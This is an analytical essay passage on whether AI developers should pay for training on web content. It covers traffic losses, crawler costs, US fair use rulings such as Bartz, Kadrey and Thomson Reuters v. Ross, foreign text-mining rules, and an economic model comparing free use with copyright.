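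The advertising company Teads reported that page views across its publishers fell by 10 to 15 percent in the third quarter of 2025. In April 2026 the German publisher Bauer announced that it would close its digital subsidiary and cut 160 jobs, giving the loss of clicks to AI Overviews as one of three reasons. These reports are consistent with Agarwal and Sen's experiment, but they don't show how much of the loss AI caused. News may not be the worst affected, since health and education sites had the sharpest falls in data from the advertising exchange Index Exchange.

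News sites lose income mainly when AI systems retrieve their articles and display the content in answers, so a fee for each such use would come closer to replacing that income than a single payment for the archive. Courts consider lost sales when they decide whether copying is lawful, but they don't always count the same losses as economists do.

### What it costs to serve crawlers

Site owners also have to pay for the computers and bandwidth that serve crawlers, even if they lose no readers. Dataconomy (2025) repeats a Business Insider report about a developer whose client's cloud bill doubled. PPC Land reports that PatronView, a database for people who research donors, blocked Amazon's crawler after counting about 117,000 requests a day.

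Wikipedia's human traffic fell by 8 percent in a year, but its total traffic rose because crawler traffic grew by more than human traffic fell. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, depends on donations, and it now has fewer readers to ask for them while serving more visits.

Cloudflare estimates that more than half of the crawling by bots it considers legitimate goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit. A charge for each page would discourage this waste. At one cent a page, Amazon would pay $427,000 a year for the 117,000 requests a day it makes to PatronView, and would presumably make far fewer.

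A payment for training alone would cover less and less of the cost. Training accounted for 44 percent of AI crawlers' requests in October 2026, about the same as in January, while the share for search and retrieval rose from 2.6 to 11.6 percent. Most of the remaining requests came from crawlers with several purposes, including training.

### Do people publish less?

Programmers clearly post fewer questions on Stack Overflow than they used to, and the loss isn't limited to easy questions. Han and colleagues found that advanced questions made up a growing share of a much smaller total. If the shares for their sample apply to the whole site, programmers posted about 200,000 advanced questions in 2022. In 2025 they would have posted only about 59,000, even if the highest share, reached late that year, had held all year.

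AI developers may lose little when people stop posting repeated questions, because the archive already contains many similar ones with answers. New questions are more useful, since people ask them when software changes or when nobody has documented a problem. Programmers still write about these problems, but now they often do so in private, to a chatbot. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, only the chatbot's developer can learn from those conversations.

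Contributions to Wikipedia show less sign of a decline. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compares articles that resemble ChatGPT's output with articles that don't. After ChatGPT's release, the similar articles lost views relative to the others, but the evidence that they also received fewer edits was inconclusive. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) reports no significant change in the number of people editing the English edition. Editors may react more slowly than readers. Many editors began as readers, so a fall in visits today could mean fewer new editors in a few years.

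Nobody has a good count of how much people write on the web as a whole. The number of new pages is a poor guide, because a growing share of them contains AI-generated text. Some individual sites have closed, such as Overfishing.org, a noncommercial reference site that shut down after 21 years when it lost its visitors to AI summaries. But sites have always closed, and few studies compare the rate of closures before and after 2022. It's also uncertain how many paywalls are a response to AI, since many newspapers had them long before chatbots.

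Quality is even harder to measure. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts on Stack Overflow received about as many votes as before, so other users judged the remaining posts to be no worse. The researchers took this to mean that the site was losing good posts as well as bad ones.

The effect of losing visitors depends on why people publish. A recipe site funded by advertising loses income when it loses visits. Wikipedia's editors and Stack Overflow's answerers aren't paid, so they lose no income, but they may lose the readers, thanks and reputation that made the work worthwhile. A question-and-answer site can also run out of questions, even if its volunteers are still willing to answer them. People who want sympathy or company may be less likely to switch to AI. According to research that Ibrahim and Zaki cite, people rate a supportive message as less helpful once they know that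 an AI wrote it. Economists have formally modelled how incentives to publish respond to payment.

Some publishers gain when AI products use their pages. A manufacturer wants chatbots to describe its products correctly, and a charity or government office may care more about spreading advice than about getting visits. SEOmator, which sells tools for getting websites noticed, received 2.9 percent of its visits from AI assistants in October 2026, up from 2.6 percent in September. Google's AI Overviews often cite Reddit. One study that Ibrahim and Zaki cite found that the Overviews increased comments in Reddit communities by 12 percent, with no detectable change in posts.

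Even news publishers may benefit from letting AI crawlers read their sites. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that publishers who blocked the crawlers lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. They think this was mainly because fewer people saw the publishers' names in AI answers. The estimate is uncertain, since an earlier version of the study put the loss at 23 percent of monthly visits for large publishers.

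## When does the law require payment?

A developer's expected liability for copying web pages without a licence depends on which country's law applies and how judges interpret it. In the United States, the developer pays only legal fees if a court finds that the copying was fair use. Otherwise, the amount depends heavily on whether the copyright was registered, which most people who write for the web have never done.

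### What a claim is worth

An owner who wins a US copyright case can ask for its actual losses and the infringer's profits, or for statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. Statutory damages range from $750 to $30,000 a work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. To qualify for them, the owner must have registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the copying began or within three months of publication. The owner of an American work must also register it before suing. Book publishers register routinely, but few bloggers or forum members do. Since 2024, news sites have been able to register a month of updates together.

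If the copyright in a 2,000-word blog post is registered, a 1 in 335,000 chance of owing the $750 minimum costs a developer about a fifth of a cent on average, the same as the post's break-even price. If it isn't registered, the author has to prove a loss, and the fee a developer might have paid for the post is far less than the cost of registering it. Equally good posts can therefore carry very different legal risks, and for the great majority of web pages the risk is close to zero even if training is not fair use.

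### The four factors

US judges decide whether copying is fair by weighing four factors together, with no fixed formula. The defendant has to prove the defence.

1. **The purpose and character of the use.** Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose and doesn't simply replace the original. Developers argue that a model learns patterns of language from a text, whereas people read the text for what it says. Rights holders answer that the developer wants the writing itself, so that its product can write similar things.
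2. **The nature of the copied work.** Fiction gets more protection than factual writing, and unpublished work more than published. Web pages are published and often factual, which helps developers.
3. **The amount copied.** A crawler copies whole pages. This doesn't settle the matter, because Google won a case in 2015 after scanning millions of complete books for a search tool that showed only snippets.
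4. **The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.** This covers lost sales and also lost licence fees in some markets, though judges disagree about which markets count.

The first and fourth factors have decided most of the argument over AI.

### A bought book and a pirated one

Three authors sued Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

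Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled on each use separately in June 2025. He found that training was fair and called it "exceedingly transformative" (Jahner, 2026, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*). The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. He found that scanning the purchased books was also fair, because Anthropic only replaced a paper copy with a digital one. He ruled that building a permanent library of pirated books was not fair, whatever Anthropic later did with them.

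Anthropic had won on training but faced a class action over the library, which it settled for $1.5 billion. The settlement covers about 482,000 works, at about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees. Statutory damages for the same works would have ranged from $362 million at the minimum to $72 billion at the maximum for wilful copying. The settlement covers far fewer works than the seven million files in the library because many files were duplicates or books whose owners had not registered them in time. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files and received no licence for future training. Because the case ended in a settlement, no appeals court will review Alsup's ruling on training.

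Under Judge Alsup's reasoning, the price of training on a book is the price of a second-hand copy. Anthropic paid $3,100 per book, a figure often cited as the price of training, because it had obtained the books without buying them. A publicly available web page has no purchase price, and its owner sends a copy to anyone who requests it. If another judge applied Alsup's reasoning to such pages, developers would owe nothing for training on them. However, Alsup's case involved only books, and he might have viewed an article copied from behind a subscription pop-up differently.

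### Market dilution

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case that thirteen authors had brought over the Llama models. But he expected many future defendants to lose. He thought Meta won because these authors had "made the wrong arguments" (quoted in Jahner).

The authors had claimed two kinds of harm. They argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but it gave no more than 50 words from any of them, even under prompting designed to extract the text. They also argued that they had lost the chance to sell Meta a licence for training, but Chhabria refused to count that loss.

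The judge thought a third argument, market dilution, might have succeeded. A model trained on books can produce an enormous number of competing books that don't copy any particular original. If readers buy some of these instead, human authors sell less and have less reason to write. The thirteen authors suing Meta had barely mentioned this argument and offered no useful evidence for it, so Meta won, but the ruling applied only to those thirteen.

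Dilution would reach well beyond books. If a developer trained a model on a hundred thousand gardening pages and its customers used the model to publish a million more, each original site would get a smaller share of readers and advertising, even though nobody had copied a sentence. In court, a site would need to show that readers treat the new pages as substitutes. It might also have to separate the effect of training on protected pages from the effect of having a capable chatbot at all. The decline of Stack Overflow is about the best evidence of this sort so far, and economists still argue over how much of it ChatGPT caused. A model trained without any one site's pages would write nearly the same articles, which is a further difficulty for a single site but not for all of them together.

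Alsup had rejected dilution, comparing the authors' complaint to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well might one day lead to competing books. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison because a child can't produce countless works in minutes. Jahner also cites Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, who says fair use has historically been concerned with competition from works substantially similar to the original. Her objection is serious because copyright has never protected writers from rivals who learned by reading them, and a court that adopts dilution has to explain why the speed and scale of the learning should change that.

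In May 2025 the US Copyright Office had taken the same side as Chhabria. In an advance version of its report on generative AI training, it concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. It considered non-commercial research the most likely to qualify, and the least likely to be companies copying vast numbers of works to make content that competes with them in existing markets, especially if the companies had obtained the works illegally. The Office accepted dilution as a form of harm, though it admitted that the courts had no precedent for it. It would also count lost licence fees wherever a licensing market existed or was likely to develop. It thought retrieval was less likely than training to be transformative, because people may not open an article if a chatbot has fetched and summarised it for them. The White House dismissed the head of the Office a day after publication.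 The report doesn't bind judges, but they may follow it where they find it persuasive.

### The first ruling by an appeals court

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* was the first AI training case to reach a decision in a US appeals court, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross was a start-up with a search engine for lawyers. The engine answered questions asked in ordinary English with passages from a collection of about ten million judicial opinions, which have no copyright, and it generated no text of its own.

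Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos to teach the engine which passages answered which questions. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages, which the writers graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. They based thousands of the questions on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. A headnote is an editor's short summary of one point of law in an opinion, with a link to the passage it summarises. The passages graded "great" were usually the ones Westlaw had linked.

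Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording the memo questions followed closely, while differing from the wording of the opinions. The trial judge compared the texts and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of these headnotes had been copied. In February 2025 he reversed part of his own earlier decision and ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in those 2,243 and had no fair use defence (Bibas, 2025).

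On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were creative enough for copyright, and Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose in order to compete directly with their owner. Ross had advertised its product against Westlaw at comparable prices, and some law firms had switched.

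*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the court applied the four factors. Ross pointed out that its customers never saw a headnote, but the court looked at the purpose of the finished product. That purpose was to help people find relevant law, as Westlaw does, and the court called the use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross also relied on earlier cases in which software companies had lawfully copied code because their programs couldn't work together otherwise. But Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying". The second factor slightly favoured Ross because headnotes are published and largely factual.

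The appeals court disagreed with the trial judge, Bibas, on the third factor. Bibas had counted it in Ross's favour because none of the copied material reached the public, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The appeals court asked whether Ross had taken more than it needed and found that it had, although Ross put its taking at only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. This could matter to chatbot developers, who copy entire works but show users little of them. Bibas's test would usually favour them, while the result under the appeals court's test would depend on whether they needed everything they copied.

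Developers say they need the works, but experiments with openly licensed text raise some doubt about this. If a model trained only on such text does nearly as well, a rights holder can argue that the developer copied other people's pages only because it was easier. The developer can reply that models trained on open text are weak on everyday subjects, and that the personal sites covering those subjects have no free substitute.

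Dave Hansen argues in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways. There are only a few ways to state a rule of law briefly. The same question would arise for the many web pages that state plain facts.

### What the court said about a market for training data

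Commentators disagree about whether the appeals court also recognised a market for AI training licences. Mills presents this as the main point of the ruling and quotes the court as saying that the market for licensing headnotes as training text "is rapidly developing". In Mills's account, the lack of licences to outsiders did not prove that there was no market, partly because Thomson Reuters used the headnotes to train its own products. Brinsa says the court found market harm because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

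Mills's article is unreliable, since it also says the Third Circuit affirmed Alsup's ruling in *Bartz*, a case from another part of the country that never reached that court. But the opinion does record that Thomson Reuters trained an AI search function on its headnotes. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), the trial judge, Bibas, relied on both kinds of harm, finding that Ross had affected Westlaw's research business and its right to sell data for training. He faulted Ross for not showing that a market for training data could not exist.

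Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* describes how the two sides argued about this again on appeal. Thomson Reuters pointed out that Ross had asked for a licence, been refused, and then paid a third party for training material. Ross replied that there could hardly be a market when it was the only company to have used headnotes for AI.

In its summary of the decision, the court gives Ross's similar purpose and aim of competing directly as its reasons. It doesn't mention training licences there, though it may well have mentioned a licensing market elsewhere as an additional harm. Mills reads the decision more broadly, to mean that training is unfair wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Developers would lose most cases under that reading, but the court's summary doesn't support it.

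The ruling is easy to distinguish from the chatbot cases. Before the decision, Jake Linford, a law professor at Florida State University, told Jahner that AI companies could easily argue that a win for Thomson Reuters applied only to the facts of that case. The Copyright Alliance, a group for rights holders, disagrees in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Ross built one product to replace one source. A chatbot answers questions on many subjects and also writes letters and code, so a court could regard its general purpose as new. But if the court looked at what the chatbot does for someone with a programming question, its purpose would look very similar to Stack Overflow's.

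### The circularity problem

A claim for lost training fees runs into a logical difficulty:

1. A publisher says that it has lost the fee a developer should have paid.
2. The developer owed a fee only if it needed permission.
3. It needed permission only if the copying was not fair use.
4. The publisher's evidence that the copying was not fair use is the lost fee.

Any owner could make this argument about any use, including quotation in a hostile book review, so courts have had to limit it. In 1994 the federal appeals court in New York ruled on scientists at the oil company Texaco who had photocopied journal articles. It counted lost fees, but only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Photocopying met that test because a clearing house was already selling licences for it. In 2006 the same court ruled on a book about the Grateful Dead that had reproduced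 the band's old concert posters at a small size. The publisher had paid other owners for images, but the court refused to treat this as proof of harm, because an owner can't create a right to be paid for a transformative use by selling licences for it.

Taken together, the cases make the fourth fair use factor (market harm) depend on the first (the purpose of the use). If training is transformative, the licences that other companies bought don't matter much. Otherwise, they are evidence of a market that free copying damages. This avoids the circular argument that copying causes harm because the copier didn't pay for a licence. But the outcome then depends mostly on how a judge views the purpose of training, and judges have reached different results.

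| | Was the use transformative? | Lost fees for training licences | Competition from outputs that copy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross*, trial court, February 2025 | No | Counted | Counted |
| Copyright Office, May 2025 | Depends on the use | Count if a market exists or is likely | Counts |
| *Bartz*, June 2025 | Yes | Not counted | Not counted |
| *Kadrey*, June 2025 | Yes | Not counted | Counts if proved |
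| *Ross*, appeals court, September 2026 | Minimally, at best | Accounts differ | Counted |

Each new licensing deal makes it easier to argue that a market for training data exists. A cautious company may buy a licence it doesn't need because the fee is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit. Rights holders then cite the licence as normal practice, which gives the next company more reason to buy one. The law professor James Gibson described this process in 2007. The process gives developers a reason to keep contracts confidential, though a developer may not object to the legal risk its deal creates for rivals.

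In early 2024, when few licensing deals were public, Anthropic argued in a lawsuit brought by music publishers that no workable market existed. Its expert, the economist Steven Peterson, wrote that a competitive market in licences for the data behind leading models "would be impracticable". A year later, Barcott (2025) replied that the deals had all but destroyed this argument for fair use. His best example was HarperCollins's deal with Microsoft. Barcott has an interest in the question, because his own books were in the pirated Books3 collection and he has signed up with an agency that sells training rights.

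The deals did not have the effect in court that Barcott expected, because three months after he wrote, Alsup and Chhabria both declined to count lost training fees. The deals also don't refute Peterson's claim, which was about licensing all the data for a leading model. At just $10 per domain, finding and contracting with the owners of the 34.2 million domains in Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl would cost $342 million before any licensing fees. That is about 27 times the computing cost of training a 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens.

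Peterson is therefore probably right about the web as a whole, and Barcott is probably right about large publishers. A court could follow the evidence and recognise a licensing market for news archives but not for hobby sites. Owners who can already sell licences would then have a stronger legal right to be paid, while those who can't would have no such right.

### The cases still to come

The most important case for web pages is The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023, which a New York court is hearing together with similar claims by other publishers and authors. As of November 2026, the judge had not decided whether the training was fair use. He must follow the precedents on photocopies and concert posters, but not the Third Circuit's *Ross* ruling, because that circuit covers only Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. He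 may still find the ruling persuasive. Lawyers expect rights holders to test its reasoning almost immediately in the pending AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

The US government supports the developers in the New York litigation, but its opinion doesn't bind the court. A similar argument failed for Ross, which had pointed the Third Circuit to a Justice Department statement. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement didn't support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

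Some owners now sue over how a developer got the text, which lets them argue about something other than fair use. On 19 October 2026, Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic, and Mills reports that they accuse it of breaking their terms of service and bypassing technical protections. US law sets separate damages of $200 to $2,500 for each time someone bypasses such protections, which could add up quickly for a site with millions of pages.

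A site can make this claim only if it has a barrier that actually blocks access. In December 2025 the judge in the New York litigation dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's version of the claim, which was based on robots.txt, because the file is only a request. A site that requires a login to read its text has a much stronger claim. Owners therefore have a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to block access instead of relying on robots.txt.

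### Rules in other countries

Other governments have written specific rules for automated text analysis, which give developers more certainty than the four-factor fair use test can. India has proposed making licences mandatory. The table compares the rules for commercial training in five other places.

| | Is a licence necessary for commercial training? | Can an owner refuse? | Main limits on free use |
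|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not if the use is fair | No formal procedure | The four factors |
| European Union | Not unless the owner has opted out | Yes, in machine-readable form for online content | Lawful access |
| Japan | Usually not | No general opt-out | No unreasonable harm to the owner |
| Singapore | No | No, not even by contract | Lawful access and limits on sharing copies |
| United Kingdom | Yes, if the copying takes place there | Yes, by withholding a licence | Exception for non-commercial research only |

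The European Union's 2019 copyright directive contains two text and data mining exceptions. One allows research organisations and cultural institutions to mine works for scientific research, and owners can't opt out of it. The other allows anyone to mine works for any purpose unless the owner has reserved the right. Under the second exception, owners can demand a fee only if they have properly reserved that right.

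Courts have been strict about what counts as a valid opt-out. In 2024 a court in Amsterdam found that the publisher DPG Media's opt-out was not valid against a news-monitoring service, because DPG's robots.txt file excluded certain AI crawlers by name but not the service's. In Hamburg, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his pictures to build its image dataset, and an appeals court ruled for LAION in December 2025. The site that hosted the picture had forbidden automated copying in ordinary English, but the court was not satisfied that software could have understood this in 2021. Language models can understand such a sentence today, so the same words might now be enough.

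A Munich court was less favourable to developers. In November 2025 it ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, because OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs almost word for word in response to simple prompts. The court held that the models therefore contained copies, and that the mining exception allows analysis of a work but not its permanent storage in a model. OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering an appeal. The ruling could be expensive for developers if higher courts adopt it. It matters less for ordinary web pages than for lyrics, because lyrics appear on so many sites that models memorise them easily. In April 2025 a Hungarian court asked the EU's highest court whether training and chatbot answers infringe press publishers' rights.

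Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers releasing new general-purpose models to adopt a policy for respecting opt-outs and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The summary lists large datasets and the most heavily crawled domains, so major publishers can use it to learn that a developer used their sites, but small publishers rarely can.

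Since 2019, Japan has allowed anyone, including companies, to copy works for data analysis, as long as the purpose isn't to enjoy the ideas or feelings the works express. The exception doesn't apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. In 2024 the Agency for Cultural Affairs gave an example that amounts to a kind of opt-out. If a site uses robots.txt to block AI crawlers from material it evidently plans to sell as a database, the exception may not cover a developer that copies the material anyway.

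Singapore's 2021 law goes further, since a news site can't override it by forbidding mining in its contract with readers. But a developer still needs lawful access, so it can't break through a paywall, and it can't knowingly use pirated copies. A site in Singapore that wants to be paid therefore has to rely on a technical barrier.

The United Kingdom is the strictest of the five because its exception covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out system similar to the EU's and received more than 11,000 responses. Three percent of those who used the online survey supported the proposal, while 88 percent wanted the law to require developers to get a licence in every case. In March 2026 the government announced that it no longer had a preferred option, and it left the law unchanged.

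### Do developers move to the countries with the loosest rules?

Copyright law applies country by country, so a strict rule in one country does not cover copying done for training in another. The photo agency Getty Images faced this limit when it sued Stability AI, a London company, in the English High Court. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the 2025 trial because it had no evidence that Stability had trained its image model in Britain. It went on to argue that the finished model was an illegal copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected this argument in November 2025 because the model did not store the photographs, but she gave Getty permission to appeal the point.

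Training text is easy to move between countries. Fifteen trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 hours. A developer can therefore have its offices in London, train its model in Texas and sell the result in both places. If the English ruling stands, Britain's licensing rule may discourage training in Britain without bringing British writers much money.

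A recital in the EU's AI Act states that any provider selling a model in the EU should respect opt-outs under EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model. Recitals explain a law but don't create duties by themselves. A court might also refuse to apply European copyright rules to copying in another country. But a developer that wants European customers has a reason to comply even if the recital might not bind it.

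There is little evidence that copyright rules have moved much commercial training from one country to another. Japan and Singapore have had some of the loosest rules for years, yet most of the leading models come from companies in the United States, where the law is uncertain, and in China. Mistral grew in France under the opt-out system. Chips, electricity, investors and skilled staff probably influence the choice of location far more. The best evidence that the rules matter comes from universities. Christian Handke, Lucie Guibault and Joan-Josep Vallbé found in 2021 that data mining made up a smaller share of published research in countries where researchers needed the rights holder's consent. But academics can't easily move their work abroad, so companies that can may show no such effect.

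Retrieval is harder than training to move to a country with looser copyright law, because a chatbot shows the text to users in the country where the owner can sue. The Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun sued Perplexity in Tokyo in August 2025, despite Japan's generous exception for AI training. It demanded about ¥2.2 billion for the use of some 120,000 articles, or roughly $120 per article.

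## Should training on public web content be free, paid or restricted?

Legislators could let developers train on public web pages for free, make them pay, or require the owner's consent. The last two options overlap in practice, because an owner who can refuse can also ask for payment. But the arguments for them differ, since someone can think that writers deserve a share of the money without thinking that each writer should have a veto.

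### The case for free use

One more copy of a web page costs its owner almost nothing, so any fee for training will stop some uses that would have harmed nobody. The usual reply is that the same is true of novels, and copyright lets publishers charge for them because otherwise fewer people would write them. The case for free training is therefore strongest for text that already exists, such as a blog post from 2009, because paying for it now can't affect whether it was written. However, writers who see old work taken for free may expect the same to happen to their new work.

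Supporters of free use also say that licensing the web is impossible. Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that developers and rights holders can't negotiate at all. Gans's September 2024 draft gives three reasons: there are too many works, nobody can easily tell how much a single work improves a model, and each side knows things the other doesn't. These are good reasons not to require individual permission for every page, but weaker reasons not to pay, because one organisation can collect money for many owners, as happens with music on the radio.

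A third argument compares models with people. When The New York Times sued OpenAI, the company replied that its models, like people with a broad education, "learn from the enormous aggregate of human knowledge". Gans compares chatbots with a fan who answers questions about the plots of television series, someone who sells summaries of business books, and a teacher who explains economics after reading the textbooks. People don't usually think any of these requires permission, so the argument is that a chatbot doing the same shouldn't require it either.

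The comparison with a teacher fits how models learn better than how developers collect material. A developer stores copies of the pages it trains on, while a teacher doesn't keep a complete copy of every textbook in the world. A teacher also reaches only a few hundred students a year, far fewer people than a widely used model. Gans doesn't treat the comparison as decisive either. He thinks it raises the question of when learning from a work harms its creator, and that people who learn by reading rarely do much harm.

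The last argument is about competition between countries. In its September 2026 court statement, the US Justice Department described training as extraordinarily transformative and warned that restrictions could let China overtake the United States in AI, according to *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security* (2026). *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, warns that developers facing strict rules will train their models elsewhere, leaving strict countries dependent on foreign AI. It counts 40 notable models from US organisations, 15 from China and 3 from the European Union.

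Those counts are weak evidence about the effect of copyright law. ITIF says only that the gap "may reflect" access to data, among other factors, and most of its discussion of Europe concerns privacy law. Japan and Singapore have looser copyright rules than the United States and haven't overtaken it. A country can also tie a charge to sales within its borders, so a developer can't avoid it by training elsewhere.

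ITIF would limit free use through a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for developers that obey machine-readable opt-outs, filter out sensitive personal information and disclose in general terms what they trained on. Owners who object could therefore keep their pages out of training data, but they couldn't demand money for pages they had left open.

### Would fees keep small developers out?

The effect of a fee on competition depends on how the fee is calculated. At the break-even price of $0.84 per million tokens, 15 trillion tokens cost $12.6 million regardless of model size. That is 10 percent of the computing cost for a model with a trillion parameters, but more than twelve times the computing cost for one with 8 billion. A flat price per token would therefore add little to the largest developers' costs but could be ruinous for a university or start-up that trains small models.

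A flat fee is also a heavier burden for a company with few customers. A fee of $12.6 million comes to $1.26 per subscriber for a company with 10 million subscribers, but $1,260 for one with 10,000. A fee charged only on newly collected text would also favour companies that still hold old copies.

A royalty on revenue avoids most of this. At 1 percent, a start-up with $1 million in revenue would pay $10,000, and a developer with $10 billion would pay $100 million. But a royalty can't remove the cost of paperwork, which is the main small-firm problem that ITIF describes. Under European privacy law, a start-up has to complete documentation and risk assessments even if it owes nobody a fee.

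Fees matter less to companies that don't pre-train models. A start-up can build its product on another company's model. Even if text were free, it would struggle to pay the $126 million for computing needed to train a trillion-parameter model. A per-token fee would mostly reduce the number of organisations that train their own small or medium-sized models. That would still be a loss, because these include universities and nonprofits, which are among the few developers that publish what they trained on.

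### The case for payment

One argument for payment is that if AI products take writers' readers and give the writers nothing in return, fewer people will write, which will hurt both readers and developers. Copyright has always balanced the incentive to write against the drawback of making works harder to use.

The other argument for payment is backward-looking. Developers pay for chips, electricity and staff, and supporters of this argument say they should also pay for text, which they need just as much. According to Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025), the analyst Peter Csathy put the major AI companies' spending on content licences at about $1 billion, or 0.1 percent of what they expected to spend on AI. *Dream machine* (2026) describes creators' complaint that unlicensed training moves wealth from many working creatives to a few technology companies and their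 shareholders, and that the companies' products may then replace those creatives.

The fairness and incentive arguments support different payments. Paying for a 2009 blog post may be fair, but it doesn't encourage new work. The incentive argument supports paying for next year's reporting because the money could help to get it written, even if the reporter has no grievance about the past.

Both face the same practical objection, that a fee based on what a single page adds to a model would be too small for most writers to notice. A payment large enough to change behaviour would have to be based on something else, such as the readers the author has lost. Some companies are trying to measure contributions anyway. Musical AI, a start-up that raised $4.5 million in January 2026, says it calculates how much each input contributed to a model's output. This is difficult for songs, and there may be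 no meaningful way to divide credit for a generated paragraph that draws on thousands of similar pages.

### The case for restriction

Some owners would refuse to allow training at any price. A widow may be happy for strangers to read her memorial page but not want a company to train a chatbot on it. Brookings argues that creators should have the final say over how others use their work, so developers should need their explicit consent before training on it. It compares this with European privacy law, which it says requires companies to get people's agreement before collecting their data, even though the data is useful.

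Brookings objects to opt-out rules because they reverse copyright's normal default. A publisher ordinarily needs the author's permission to print a story, but under an opt-out rule, AI developers can use a work unless its owner objects. Mark Nottingham, who has long worked on internet standards, told Brookings that owners keep the same rights on paper but that the change is "a significant practical shift in power".

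The default matters because most owners state no preference. In April 2024, robots.txt files restricted 5 to 7 percent of the tokens in three well-known training datasets, so an opt-out rule based on those files would have left developers with more than 90 percent. An opt-in rule would have left them with only the content that had an open licence or explicit permission. The Common Pile, a large collection of openly licensed text, is about an eighth the size of Llama 3's training set.

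Under either an opt-in or an opt-out rule, an owner's silence doesn't show what they want. Many owners have never heard of robots.txt, and many others have abandoned their sites and wouldn't answer a request however they felt about it. The best objection to opt-in is that it treats all of them as refusing. When a page's owner can't be found, requiring permission amounts to a ban, even for nonprofits and researchers whose requests the owner might gladly have granted.

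The right to consent also belongs to the rights holder, who may not be the author, so a newspaper can license a reporter's articles against her wishes. *Dream machine* appeals to authors' moral rights, which stay with the author after a sale, and traces them to the Berne Convention of 1886. But the convention had no article on moral rights until 1928. That article covers credit for a work and objections to its distortion, and doesn't give authors a general veto over who learns from their writing.

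Many who ask for restrictions on training want them as a way to get paid. One publisher told Brookings that it was blocking AI companies "unless they come to the table with a licensing agreement". The power to refuse is useful to such a publisher mainly because it raises the price of a license.

### When free use does more good than copyright

Economists have built formal models of these choices. Gans asks whether society gains more from free use or from copyright when nobody can negotiate. Each creator in the model chooses the quality of a work, x, and making it costs x²/2. A developer chooses the quality of its AI product, y. If it trains on all the works, this costs

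y² / (2(1 + γx))

and if it trains on none of them, it costs y²/2. The constant γ measures how useful the works are for training. The AI also takes sales from creators. With probability ρ, someone who has the AI can get the work, or a good imitation, from it without buying the original.

Copyright in this model means that the developer doesn't train on the works at all, because the damages would be too high and there is nobody to negotiate with. Creators keep all their sales, but the AI is worse. Free use gives the developer everything. Creators expect to lose sales, so they put less effort into their works. Free use produces the greater total benefit if

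γ > ρ² / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the average for all creators.

If γ is 1, training on works of the quality made under copyright would cut the developer's costs by a fifth. If the AI replaces 20 percent of purchases, the right-hand side is 0.025, far below 1, so free use is better. If it replaces 80 percent, the right-hand side is 1.6, so copyright is better. The total benefit in the table is the sum of the gains to consumers, creators and the developer.

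| Rule | Purchases at risk (ρ) | Quality of works | Quality of AI | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 20% or 80% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Free use | 20% | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| Free use | 80% | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| Free use, with compensation for lost sales | 20% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.69 |
| Free use, with compensation for lost sales | 80% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.71 |

When 80 percent of purchases are at risk, creators make such poor works under free use that even the AI gains little from them. Copyright then does slightly better than free use.

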